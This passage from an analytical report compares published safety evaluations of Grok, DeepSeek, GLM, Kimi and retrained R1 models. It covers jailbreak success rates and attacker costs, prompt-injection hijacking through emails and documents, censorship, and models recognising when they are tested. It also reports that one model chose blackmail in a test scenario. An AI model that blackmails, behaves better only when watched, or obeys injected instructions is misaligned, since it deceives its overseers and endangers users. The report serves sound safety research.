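Microsoft continued to find Grok models less safe than others it offered. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* warns of "significantly higher jailbreak success rates", and its *grok-4.3* repeats the warning for Grok 4.3. xAI reported jailbreak figures between 0.00 and 0.02 for Grok 4.20.

Different definitions of harm explain some of the disagreement. Microsoft's evaluations cover hateful, sexual and violent content as well as the glorification of self-harm, while xAI's policy focuses on criminal intent and deliberately allows many controversial requests. A model could follow xAI's rules perfectly and still do badly in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft does not publish enough detail on these pages to show how much of the jailbreak gap comes from the different definitions. Microsoft sells access to Grok, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate the model's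 faults, but it also has a large financial interest in OpenAI.

The results from Timm and colleagues are harder to attribute to a difference in policy, because their tests concern help with serious attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker using the team's software would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was more than $14,000.

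xAI's 0.73% for Grok 4.5 does not contradict this. As with DeepSeek-V3.1, a low average over many attacks can hide a few that work nearly every time, so the cost of finding one of those is more informative about determined misuse.

A model that refuses more harmful or borderline requests can still be easier to jailbreak. On HackerBench, xAI's private test of cybersecurity requests, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the harmful or borderline ones and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. In FAR.AI's test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the cyberattack jailbreaks, while cyberattacks were Grok's weakest area. xAI decided which borderline requests a model should refuse on HackerBench, and other companies may allow more of them on purpose because defenders need help with much of the same work as attackers.

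FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". This claim has good support, because the attacks that worked on Grok were of known types for which defences already existed. FAR.AI also attributes the strongest safeguards to "more than a year of steady investment" in layers of defence, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for what any of the developers spent.

The biotechnology company LatchBio gave AI agents 46 hazardous biology tasks disguised as ordinary research, along with routine tasks that they should complete. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model scored above 50% on both. Grok 4.6 had refused 100% of the dangerous questions in xAI's own biology test, which were easier to refuse because the danger was visible.

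LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* calls the version then in use a significant improvement on versions LatchBio had tested earlier. As with Grok 4 in 2025, a safety score may go out of date within weeks if the developer keeps changing the safeguards. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company announced another set of safeguards with Grok 4.7 in September 2026, along with record results on HackerBench and LatchBio's test.

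### Can capability make safeguards work better?

xAI's explanation for its August 2025 results gives capability an indirect role. It reports that Grok 4 could be seen "explicitly reasoning over the policy", and that this helped the model refuse more harmful requests without refusing innocent ones. On this account, a refusal policy works well because the model is good at reasoning and following instructions. A weaker model might misread the policy or forget it halfway through a long conversation.

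The equation used so far cannot express this idea, because it adds the effects of capability and effort separately. A version that can is

S = a + bC + gE + hCE

where h measures how much the two reinforce each other. One more unit of effort now adds g + hC to the score, so if h is positive, the same safeguard does more for a more capable model. One more unit of capability adds b + hE. If b is close to zero, capability then does almost nothing for a model whose developer has made no effort, which would fit Grok 4's performance without a system prompt.

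SplxAI's test of Grok 4 cannot show whether h is positive. The 98-point improvement equals (g + hC)(E₁ − E₀), and because the test covers only one value of C, it cannot separate g from h. That would require testing at least two models of different capability, each with and without the same safeguard.

SPLX's August test has this design, and its results go against xAI's account. The basic prompt raised GPT-4o's safety score by 74.5 points but GPT-5's by only 43.6, though GPT-5 is far more capable. Taken at face value, that makes h negative. However, the two models differed in safety training as well as capability.

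xAI's own tests give little support to the idea that reasoning is what makes the policy work. Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without reasoning. Both modes had a rate of 0.00 on direct requests, and reasoning reduced compliance on AgentHarm only from 0.10 to 0.08 and hijacking from 0.03 to 0.00. With Grok 4.1, the reasoning version did worse on every one of these tests. It answered 7% of direct harmful requests, compared with 5% for the version without reasoning, and complied with 14% of AgentHarm tasks, compared with 4%. The safeguards evidently worked without visible reasoning, at least for fairly simple requests.

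The argument that safety scores follow capability is stronger when the harm is hidden. In LatchBio's tasks, the danger might be in a data file or concealed by a misleading file name, and an agent that could not analyse the contents would have no reason to refuse. xAI describes Grok 4.6 comparing a task's stated purpose with the files it was given and refusing when they did not match. Even extensive refusal training would do little for a model that could not make that comparison.

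Better instruction-following can also help an attacker. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32% of the time when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI called this a side effect of the model getting better at following system prompts. So a more capable model may be more likely to follow both a developer's safety instructions and an attacker's harmful ones. The fixed safety prompt on Grok 4 Fast was one way to limit this risk, because customers could add to xAI's instructions but not remove them.

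Grok 4's capability may also have led xAI to put more effort into safety. The model scored 60% on a test of practical virology problems, while human experts averaged 22.1%. xAI said it added filters against biological weapons because of the model's strong biological abilities. It did not add similar filters for hacking because it judged that models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out complete attacks.

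### What refusals show about serious risk

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether its findings mattered. One objected to treating a model's willingness to say ugly things as a measure of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future). This commenter argued that the danger from current kinds of AI depends mainly on how capable they are, and that training a model to refuse offensive or harmful requests protects a company's brand but does almost nothing to stop a future system from taking power. The commenter called such training "safety theater" and said a company that skips it is not negligent.

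Another commenter accepted that capability mattered more but thought Grok's answers about nerve agents still showed that xAI was negligent compared with other companies. The disagreement is partly about what a refusal score measures. Someone can think refusals do little to reduce the largest risks and still treat refusals as a sign of how careful a company is.

A later comment strengthened this second argument by pointing out that xAI had not called its safeguards theatre. xAI claimed that Grok 4 robustly refused harmful requests, and it relied on safeguards, not on any lack of ability, to keep the model from helping with biological and chemical weapons. If those safeguards did not work, the commenter argued, xAI had failed at a basic task it had chosen to attempt, and had either not noticed or not been honest about it. The commenter added that openly admitting the safeguards were theatre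 would have been a better sign for xAI's future safety.

The sceptic's argument is fairly convincing about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. A model that declines to write propaganda could still deceive its developer, and SplxAI's test would not detect that. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may still have some bearing on this risk. A participant in the thread suggested that training a model never to say anything harmful might make it more reliable when it supervises other AI systems, or might make it less useful for that work, but expected either effect to be small.

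The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. A model that outperforms experts on virology problems might help someone cause a very large number of deaths, even if the model has no goals of its own. Refusals and filters help prevent this harm, and they matter more as models become more capable. The LessWrong examples do not show that Grok 4 gave anyone that kind of help, since the tester did not ask it about advanced biological weapons. The tester was more worried that people in crisis could easily get encouragement or instructions for self-harm, and argued that even imperfect resistance to jailbreaks "adds some friction".

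The July failures are stronger evidence about xAI's priorities than a low score alone would be. xAI later acknowledged that its earlier models had helped with serious crime, and it needed only about six weeks to put a written refusal policy in place and report rates near zero. It could probably have done much of this before launch. But the quick fix also limits what the later scores can show, because a company can fix its answers to plain requests long before it builds defences that would withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

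## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: similar capability, different resistance

xAI taught Grok 4 to refuse plain requests within weeks, but Grok 4.5 was still cheap to jailbreak a year later. The gap between these two kinds of protection is even wider in V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in April 2026.

GLM-5.2 is an unusually good comparison for V4 Pro. Z.ai, a Beijing company that Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019, released it on 16 June 2026. Both are Chinese open-weight models that reason before they answer, they came out about two months apart, and CAISI ran both on its own servers without adding filters. These factors therefore can't easily explain a difference between the models in CAISI's tests. The earlier comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek's models controlled for fewer of them, because the developers worked in different countries under different laws.

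### How closely the two models match

The table shows scores out of 100 from CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, published by NIST, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for scale.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 |
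| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cybersecurity) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 |

On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the two models are never more than 2.1 points apart, and chance could easily account for each gap. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, is probably the most informative of the seven because CAISI keeps it private, so neither company could have trained on it. Both models' PortBench scores were only a little over half of GPT-5.5's.

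CAISI (2026) combines such results into one capability level using item response theory, an approach from school testing. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

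By this measure, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5. GLM-5.2 was somewhat ahead overall, about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5. Cybersecurity may account for much of that lead, since V4 Pro's score of 32 in the table (an estimate from part of the test) is seven points below GLM-5.2's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 stronger at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, while V4 Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. The difference was larger in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

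The two models are thus well matched in science, mathematics and ordinary programming, but GLM-5.2 is better at hacking, so if it refuses more hacking requests than V4 Pro, a lack of skill isn't the reason.

### V4 Pro's refusals under attack

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI sent V4 Pro requests for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks. One succeeded every time, and the other two succeeded 99.6% of the time. They estimate that the quickest attack takes an attacker about 15 minutes and the slowest takes two and a half hours.

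Someone had already shared the quickest jailbreak on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes. This is better evidence about DeepSeek's effort than the success rate alone, because trying a known jailbreak on a new model before release takes very little work. DeepSeek either did not run that check or failed to fix what it found.

The team attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API, so the tests covered any filter DeepSeek runs there as well as the model itself. In DeepSeek's own tests, its filter had stopped most jailbreaks of R1. Either DeepSeek did not apply a similar filter to the API, or the filter missed these attacks.

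Safety training can evidently stop a model from answering direct harmful requests but still leave it with almost no resistance to attacks. The equation S = a + bC + gE cannot show this difference because it has only one safety score and one kind of effort.

Other tests of V4 Pro gave less extreme results in both directions. In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the firm Superagent.sh carried out, V4 Pro refused only 70.5% of HarmBench requests, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 each refused between 96% and 99%. The perfect record in FAR.AI's test therefore does not extend to every kind of harm. HarmBench also covers subjects such as copyright and harassment, which DeepSeek may have given less attention than weapons.

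In the same study, jailbreaks from one published set succeeded against V4 Pro only 11% of the time. But when an AI agent invented new jailbreaks and adapted them to each model, 9 of its 12 ideas worked on V4 Pro, compared with 5 of 12 on Kimi K2.6 and 1 of 12 on Opus 4.8. These counts include harmful material in a model's visible reasoning, and 12 ideas per model is a small sample. Still, V4 Pro's 11% rate depended heavily on attackers not adapting.

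Agarwal (2026) reported a much better result for V4 Pro in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. On StrongREJECT, where scores run from 0 to 1 and lower is safer, V4 Pro scored 0.032, GPT-4o 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. Agarwal calls this a test of jailbreak robustness, but the audit's main run used 313 prompts, the number of plain forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, so it may have measured direct refusals instead. If so, the result would agree with FAR.AI's finding that V4 Pro refuses plain requests, but would not show how well it resists jailbreak attacks.

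### What changed between R1 and V4 Pro

DeepSeek's models became far more capable in the 15 months between R1 and V4 Pro. In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 solved 44.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and V4 Pro solved 73.6%. V4 Pro also improved in science and mathematics.

DeepSeek's models probably also became better at refusing direct requests, though the evidence comes from different tests. Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own direct questions, while V4 Pro gave none in FAR.AI's test. But FAR.AI's requests may have been more blatant, and R1 already refused most requests of that kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that in tests run by Stanford University, R1 scored 0.98 out of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, a short set of plainly harmful requests, but only 0.47 on HarmBench.

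HarmBench allows a closer comparison of R1 and V4 Pro. R1 scored 47% in Stanford's test and 58% in DeepSeek's (with the reasoning hidden from the grader), and V4 Pro scored 70.5% in Ubicloud's. V4 Pro is therefore likely to be better than R1, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the three teams used different graders and selections of requests.

V4 Pro shows no sign of resisting strong attacks better than R1. Jailbreaks worked on R1 85.9% of the time in DeepSeek's tests and 100% of the time in Cisco's, and on V4 Pro 98% to 100% of the time in FAR.AI's. If capability alone made a model much harder to jailbreak, such a large rise in capability should have lowered these rates. There could still be a small benefit, which tests cannot detect when nearly every attack succeeds. For example, an attack on V4 Pro might take longer to develop than one on R1 and still succeed every time.

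The comparison also does not show that greater capability improved the direct refusals. DeepSeek could have changed its safety training between the two models, and it could have taught better refusals without a more capable model.

V4 Pro's greater capability makes jailbreaking it more dangerous. Struppek and colleagues found that the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so an attacker who gets past its refusals gets more useful help than from R1, even though the two models' attack success rates look the same.

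### GLM-5.2 in the same tests

GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro in CAISI's tests of hijacking and jailbreaks. None of CAISI's 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also appeared to withstand more rounds of CAISI's automated search for tailored attacks than the other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, and CAISI ran it five times.

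The jailbreak tests included 30 requests about hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the public jailbreak that worked best on it. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, which a count of refusals would not show, so someone who got an answer this way might have learned less than from an ordinary reply.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. This comparison avoids several problems in earlier ones because the same team ran the same tests with the same hosting arrangements, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were nearly equal in general capability. If GLM-5.2's advantage is real, the capability term in the equation, bC, can explain little of it unless the modest difference in hacking skill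 matters a great deal.

GLM-5.2 was less resistant on biology. With or without a jailbreak, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Filters on the American models may explain part of their advantage, but they can't explain why GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than V4 Pro or Kimi K2.6, since none of the three had filters.

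### When a task has no stated harmful purpose

GLM-5.2 stopped refusing when a hacking task came without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which an agent receives a vulnerable version of V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The agent then tries to build the most powerful exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) it can. GLM-5.2 could send up to 300 messages on each task and never refused to continue.

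With only ten tasks, a model that never refuses could still have a true refusal rate as high as 31%, by the exact method used earlier for Cisco's results. But the nonprofit SaferAI found the same behaviour in a separate test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark.

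V4 Pro may be slightly more cautious than GLM-5.2 about hacking tasks. UK AISI reported that safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests of either model, but that V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly when a task involved working out how a program functions without its source code. These refusals did not prevent UK AISI from completing its tests. So although GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks and hijacking better, its safeguards are not better in every area.

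The same gap appeared in Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. K3 was also more capable than GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

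More capability would probably not have fixed this. Unlike LatchBio's biology tasks, where the danger was hidden, ExploitBench's tasks are explicitly about building an exploit. A model that can build one can presumably recognize the task, so its compliance more likely reflects what the developer trained it to refuse.

A developer might also allow such work on purpose. Security teams write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such requests would be less useful for defence. The ten tasks show that GLM-5.2 will help with exploit development, but not whether Z.ai chose that policy or never considered it.

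### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Developers can make a model harder to misuse by training it to refuse, but also by leaving dangerous material out of its training data so that it learns less of the dangerous skill. Filtering the data should be harder to undo than refusal training, which matters for open-weight models because users can modify the weights to remove refusals.

Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. Moonshot also trained a version with that material, which makes this an unusually direct test of one kind of developer effort. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the version trained with that material solved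 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.

The reduction may be smaller than it looks. On Moonshot's test, K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, and all four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks (19, 17, 7 and 18 correct). If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved only two fewer because of the cuts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with the cuts, it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot made a real effort to limit misuse, but other improvements to the model raised its score on this test far more than that effort lowered it.

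Later tests support that interpretation. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models in simulated attacks on three company networks that were better defended than the one in the earlier tests. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. UK AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, but it used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, without a jailbreak, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

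In ordinary conversation, K3.1 Pro looks much like V4 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When its safeguards were attacked, the rate rose as high as 99.4%.

Tests with weaker attacks had suggested a clear difference between DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that an old public jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro but not on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026). Moonshot may have trained its models against well-known jailbreaks and DeepSeek may not have, but any such training did not protect K3.1 Pro from a stronger attack. GLM-5.2's advantage over V4 Pro could be just as limited, since CAISI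 tested its refusals with public jailbreaks.

### Why GLM-5.2 might have done better

The simplest explanation would be that Z.ai deliberately worked on safety, but the company has published little that could confirm it. NIST notes that Z.ai reported no results on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, the company also published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from TechCrunch. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 against hijacking without announcing it, and it had a commercial reason to, since few businesses want an agent that follows instructions in strangers' emails.

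Z.ai did show concern about misuse a few months later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of cybersecurity risk, even though it competes by giving its models away. But the delay isn't evidence of how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, and that model's compliance with requests to write exploits suggests that cyber risk was a lower priority when Z.ai trained it.

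GLM-5.2 could also have learned to refuse from other companies' models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had built it partly by distilling OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the outputs GLM-5.2 learned from included refusals, it may have copied those too. Its safety score would then partly reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's effort.

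Distillation would fit GLM-5.2's uneven results fairly well, but so would ordinary refusal training on openly malicious requests. A model trained on another model's answers can learn to decline such requests, but it does not acquire the separate filters around that model. American companies rely partly on those filters to block dangerous work in biology and hacking, the two areas where GLM-5.2's own safeguards were weakest. The suggestion that GLM-5.2 was distilled is unconfirmed, and distillation can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals.

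Chance could explain some results more easily than others. CAISI's hacking test had only 30 requests, so a model that answered 3 of them (10%) could have a true rate on similar requests anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The finding that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 is harder to attribute to chance, because CAISI used four malicious tasks and hid the instructions for each in three kinds of material (emails, calendar events and documents).

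A different hijacking test gives more reason for doubt. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* (2026) lists results for 50 attempts to hijack each of five models. The attacks succeeded 50% of the time against GLM-5, an earlier model in GLM-5.2's series, compared with 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% for Kimi K2.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. The 19-attempt gap between GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust than Kimi K2.6.

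Either Z.ai made its models much harder to hijack within a few months, or the two tests favoured different models. A rapid improvement would be good evidence of deliberate work, because models do not usually lose such a weakness by accident. Running both versions through the same test would show which explanation is correct.

GLM-5.2 might also have recognised that CAISI was testing it. Some models behave better when they realise they are being tested, and Neo Research found that models differ widely in how often they realise it. In fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising the test, GLM-5.1 scored 39% and V4 Pro 17%. Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. If that is right, greater capability could raise a model's safety score without making it safer in real use.

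Agarwal's audit provides some support. In a scenario where a model could choose blackmail, V4 Pro did so 98% of the time and mentioned that it might be in a test only 1% of the time. Kimi K3 usually recognised the test and chose blackmail between 4% and 26% of the time, depending on the set-up and the grader. But GPT-4o never mentioned a test and chose blackmail only 13% of the time, so failing to recognise the test cannot fully explain V4 Pro's behaviour.

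Test recognition does not explain CAISI's results very well either. If it were the main reason for good scores, Kimi K2.6 should probably have done better than GLM-5.2, since it scored well above GLM-5.2's predecessor on recognising tests. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would also have been unlikely to keep building exploits in all ten of CAISI's tasks.

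## Political censorship in R1, and versions of R1 retrained by others

Different companies made GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, so an unpublished difference in training could explain why one resisted attacks better. R1 allows two comparisons that largely avoid this problem. The first compares how R1 handles different subjects. It answered many requests about crime and weapons but avoided questions about Chinese politics. The second compares R1 with copies that outsiders retrained, some to make it safer and some to remove its political restrictions.

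### Politics and crime in the same model

Chinese rules require AI models to give accurate answers and uphold "Core Socialist Values". When the two conflict, the political requirement tends to take priority, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article about a version of R1 from the AI search company Perplexity. Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that models and applications must reflect "socialist values" before public release.

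Perplexity tested its version on 1,000 prompts about subjects that China often censors. Human and AI judges rated how much the answers evaded or censored the question. The original R1 censored about 85% of sensitive prompts and V3 about 73%, compared with 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for o3-mini and none for GPT-4o.

Microsoft's results imply a lower refusal rate. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 blocked. Their retrained model answered 99.3%, 2.2 times as many as R1, so R1 must have answered about 45%. Both companies chose subjects they already knew R1 restricted, so neither figure shows how often R1 refuses political questions in general.

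R1 answered questions about crime and other dangerous subjects far more often. In DeepSeek's own test without the filter, it refused only 5.6% of risky questions. Perplexity counted evasive answers as well as refusals, so the measures differ, but the contrast is still large.

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST. The security news site iHLS reports that the test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and that the pattern held in both English and Chinese.

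CAISI then expanded the test and ran it on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST reported in December 2025 that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. R1-0528 also answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak.

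These results suggest that developers restrict models most where they or their regulators care most. R1 was clearly able to refuse, so a general inability to do so does not explain its compliance with harmful requests. Kimi's results are also hard to explain by capability, because the same model behaved very differently in Chinese and English.

R1 was less safe than V3 on direct harmful requests, but it censored more political prompts. This suggests that reasoning training did not weaken every kind of refusal. *R1dacted* (2025) offers a possible reason. When R1 censored a political question, it skipped its usual reasoning and went straight to a refusal or a standard positive answer about China, so it had no chance to reason its way towards a fuller answer.

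### Why the contrast may be smaller than it looks

CAISI's 94% comes from a jailbreak test, but testers mostly asked the political questions directly. Political restrictions might fail just as easily against jailbreaks. The closest evidence comes from a version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained. Huawei said this version was "nearly 100 percent successful" against a mixture of toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. According to Reuters, success fell to 40% when testers disguised the requests. Huawei did not give a separate figure for politics, but 40% is a poor result for a model whose makers had worked specifically on political content.

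Some of the censorship also comes from outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 politically sensitive prompts through DeepSeek's API, and the service sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. But *R1dacted* found censorship in copies of R1 that ran locally, without DeepSeek's service. Perplexity also removed the restrictions by retraining the weights, which would not have worked if the restrictions had existed only in a filter outside the model.

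Some restrictions in the weights may not be deliberate. Chinese text probably repeats official positions more often than English text does, so a model could learn those positions from ordinary training data. That could explain much of the difference in Kimi's behavior between languages. It is a less convincing explanation of why R1 tends to skip its reasoning on these subjects, which looks more like the result of specific training.

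In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom gave R1 multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. After they retrained it, its accuracy on incitement to separatism rose by 72 percentage points, so it can't have been above 28% before. Separatism is one of the most sensitive political subjects in China, so this result suggests that R1 was not thoroughly trained on everything its regulators care about. R1 may have refused to answer some of these questions, which would have counted as errors. If refusals don't explain the low score, R1 was good at avoiding political discussion but bad at recognising incitement to separatism.

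### Six projects that retrained R1

Four projects retrained the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Perplexity made R1 1776 to remove political censorship, and Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 to remove it and also reduce harmful answers. China Unicom made a model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and Huawei and Zhejiang University together made another with the same name. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part in Huawei's project.

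The other two projects are *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Both used distilled versions of R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Each tested five sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the table shows the largest.

| New version | Model retrained | Training examples | Safety or censorship, before and after | Capability, before and after |
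|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Full R1 | About 40,000 | Sensitive prompts censored: about 85% to 0% | AIME 2024 (mathematics): 81.0% to 79.8% |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Full R1 | About 460,000 | Blocked subjects answered: about 45% to 99.3%. HarmBench ASR: down by more than half | About the same |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe (China Unicom) | Full R1 | About 50,000 | Risky questions refused: about 68% to 81% | GPQA (science): down 1.8 points |
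| DeepSeek-R1-Safe (Huawei and Zhejiang) | Full R1 | Not given | Overall defence rate: 83% after, 8 to 15 points above R1 and other models | Down less than 1% |
| RealSafe-R1 | Distilled, 32 billion | 15,000 | StrongREJECT harm score (0 to 1): 0.25 to 0.00 | Average of five tests: 69.7 to 70.3 |
| STAR-1 | Distilled, 32 billion | 1,000 | Safe answers, average of four tests: 68.4% to 96.1% | Average of five tests: 74.8 to 76.1 |

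China Unicom's refusal rates for the full R1 are calculated here from averages. Before retraining, the average refusal rate was 60.54% for all seven models and 59.36% for the six distilled ones, so the full R1's rate was 7 × 60.54 − 6 × 59.36, or about 67.6%. The same calculation gives 81.0% after retraining. The average gain across all seven models was 8.39 points, not the 18.39 given in the paper's text.

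The safety column combines opposite ideas of improvement, because Huawei considers a model safer if it declines to discuss a political subject, while Perplexity and Microsoft consider the same refusal a fault to remove. Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes training examples based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", so the different goals were part of the training.

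MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1, answered more than twice as many questions on blocked subjects as R1 but produced less than half as much harmful content on HarmBench, at about the same level of capability. Microsoft used about 350,000 examples to make the model answer more questions on blocked subjects and 110,000 to reduce harmful content. These opposite changes are good evidence that a safety score depends on what a developer works on, not only on how much work it does.

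HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which may account for some of Microsoft's gain. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Hassan and colleagues report improvements in nearly every category.

### Why retraining is better evidence of cause

If testers run R1 and a retrained copy in the same way, open weights and missing filters cannot explain a difference between them. Subtracting one version's equation from the other's leaves

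S₁ − S₀ = b(C₁ − C₀) + g(E₁ − E₀)

Here researchers can measure the change in capability, C₁ − C₀. STAR-1 raised the average safety score of the 32-billion-parameter model by 27.7 points, while its reasoning score rose by 1.3. In the 8-billion-parameter model, safety rose by 38.9 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. If capability explained both results, one more point of reasoning would have to add about 21 points of safety in the larger model and remove about 35 in the smaller one. It is much more plausible that the safety examples raised both models' safety scores.

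Wang and colleagues also tested the ordinary chat model that Alibaba had made from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's chat version | 51.2 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled version | 74.8 | 68.4 |
| Distilled version after STAR-1 | 76.1 | 96.1 |

Safety falls as capability rises from the first row to the second, then rises well above its first-row level in the third, though capability hardly changes. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that reasoning ability makes models unsafe.

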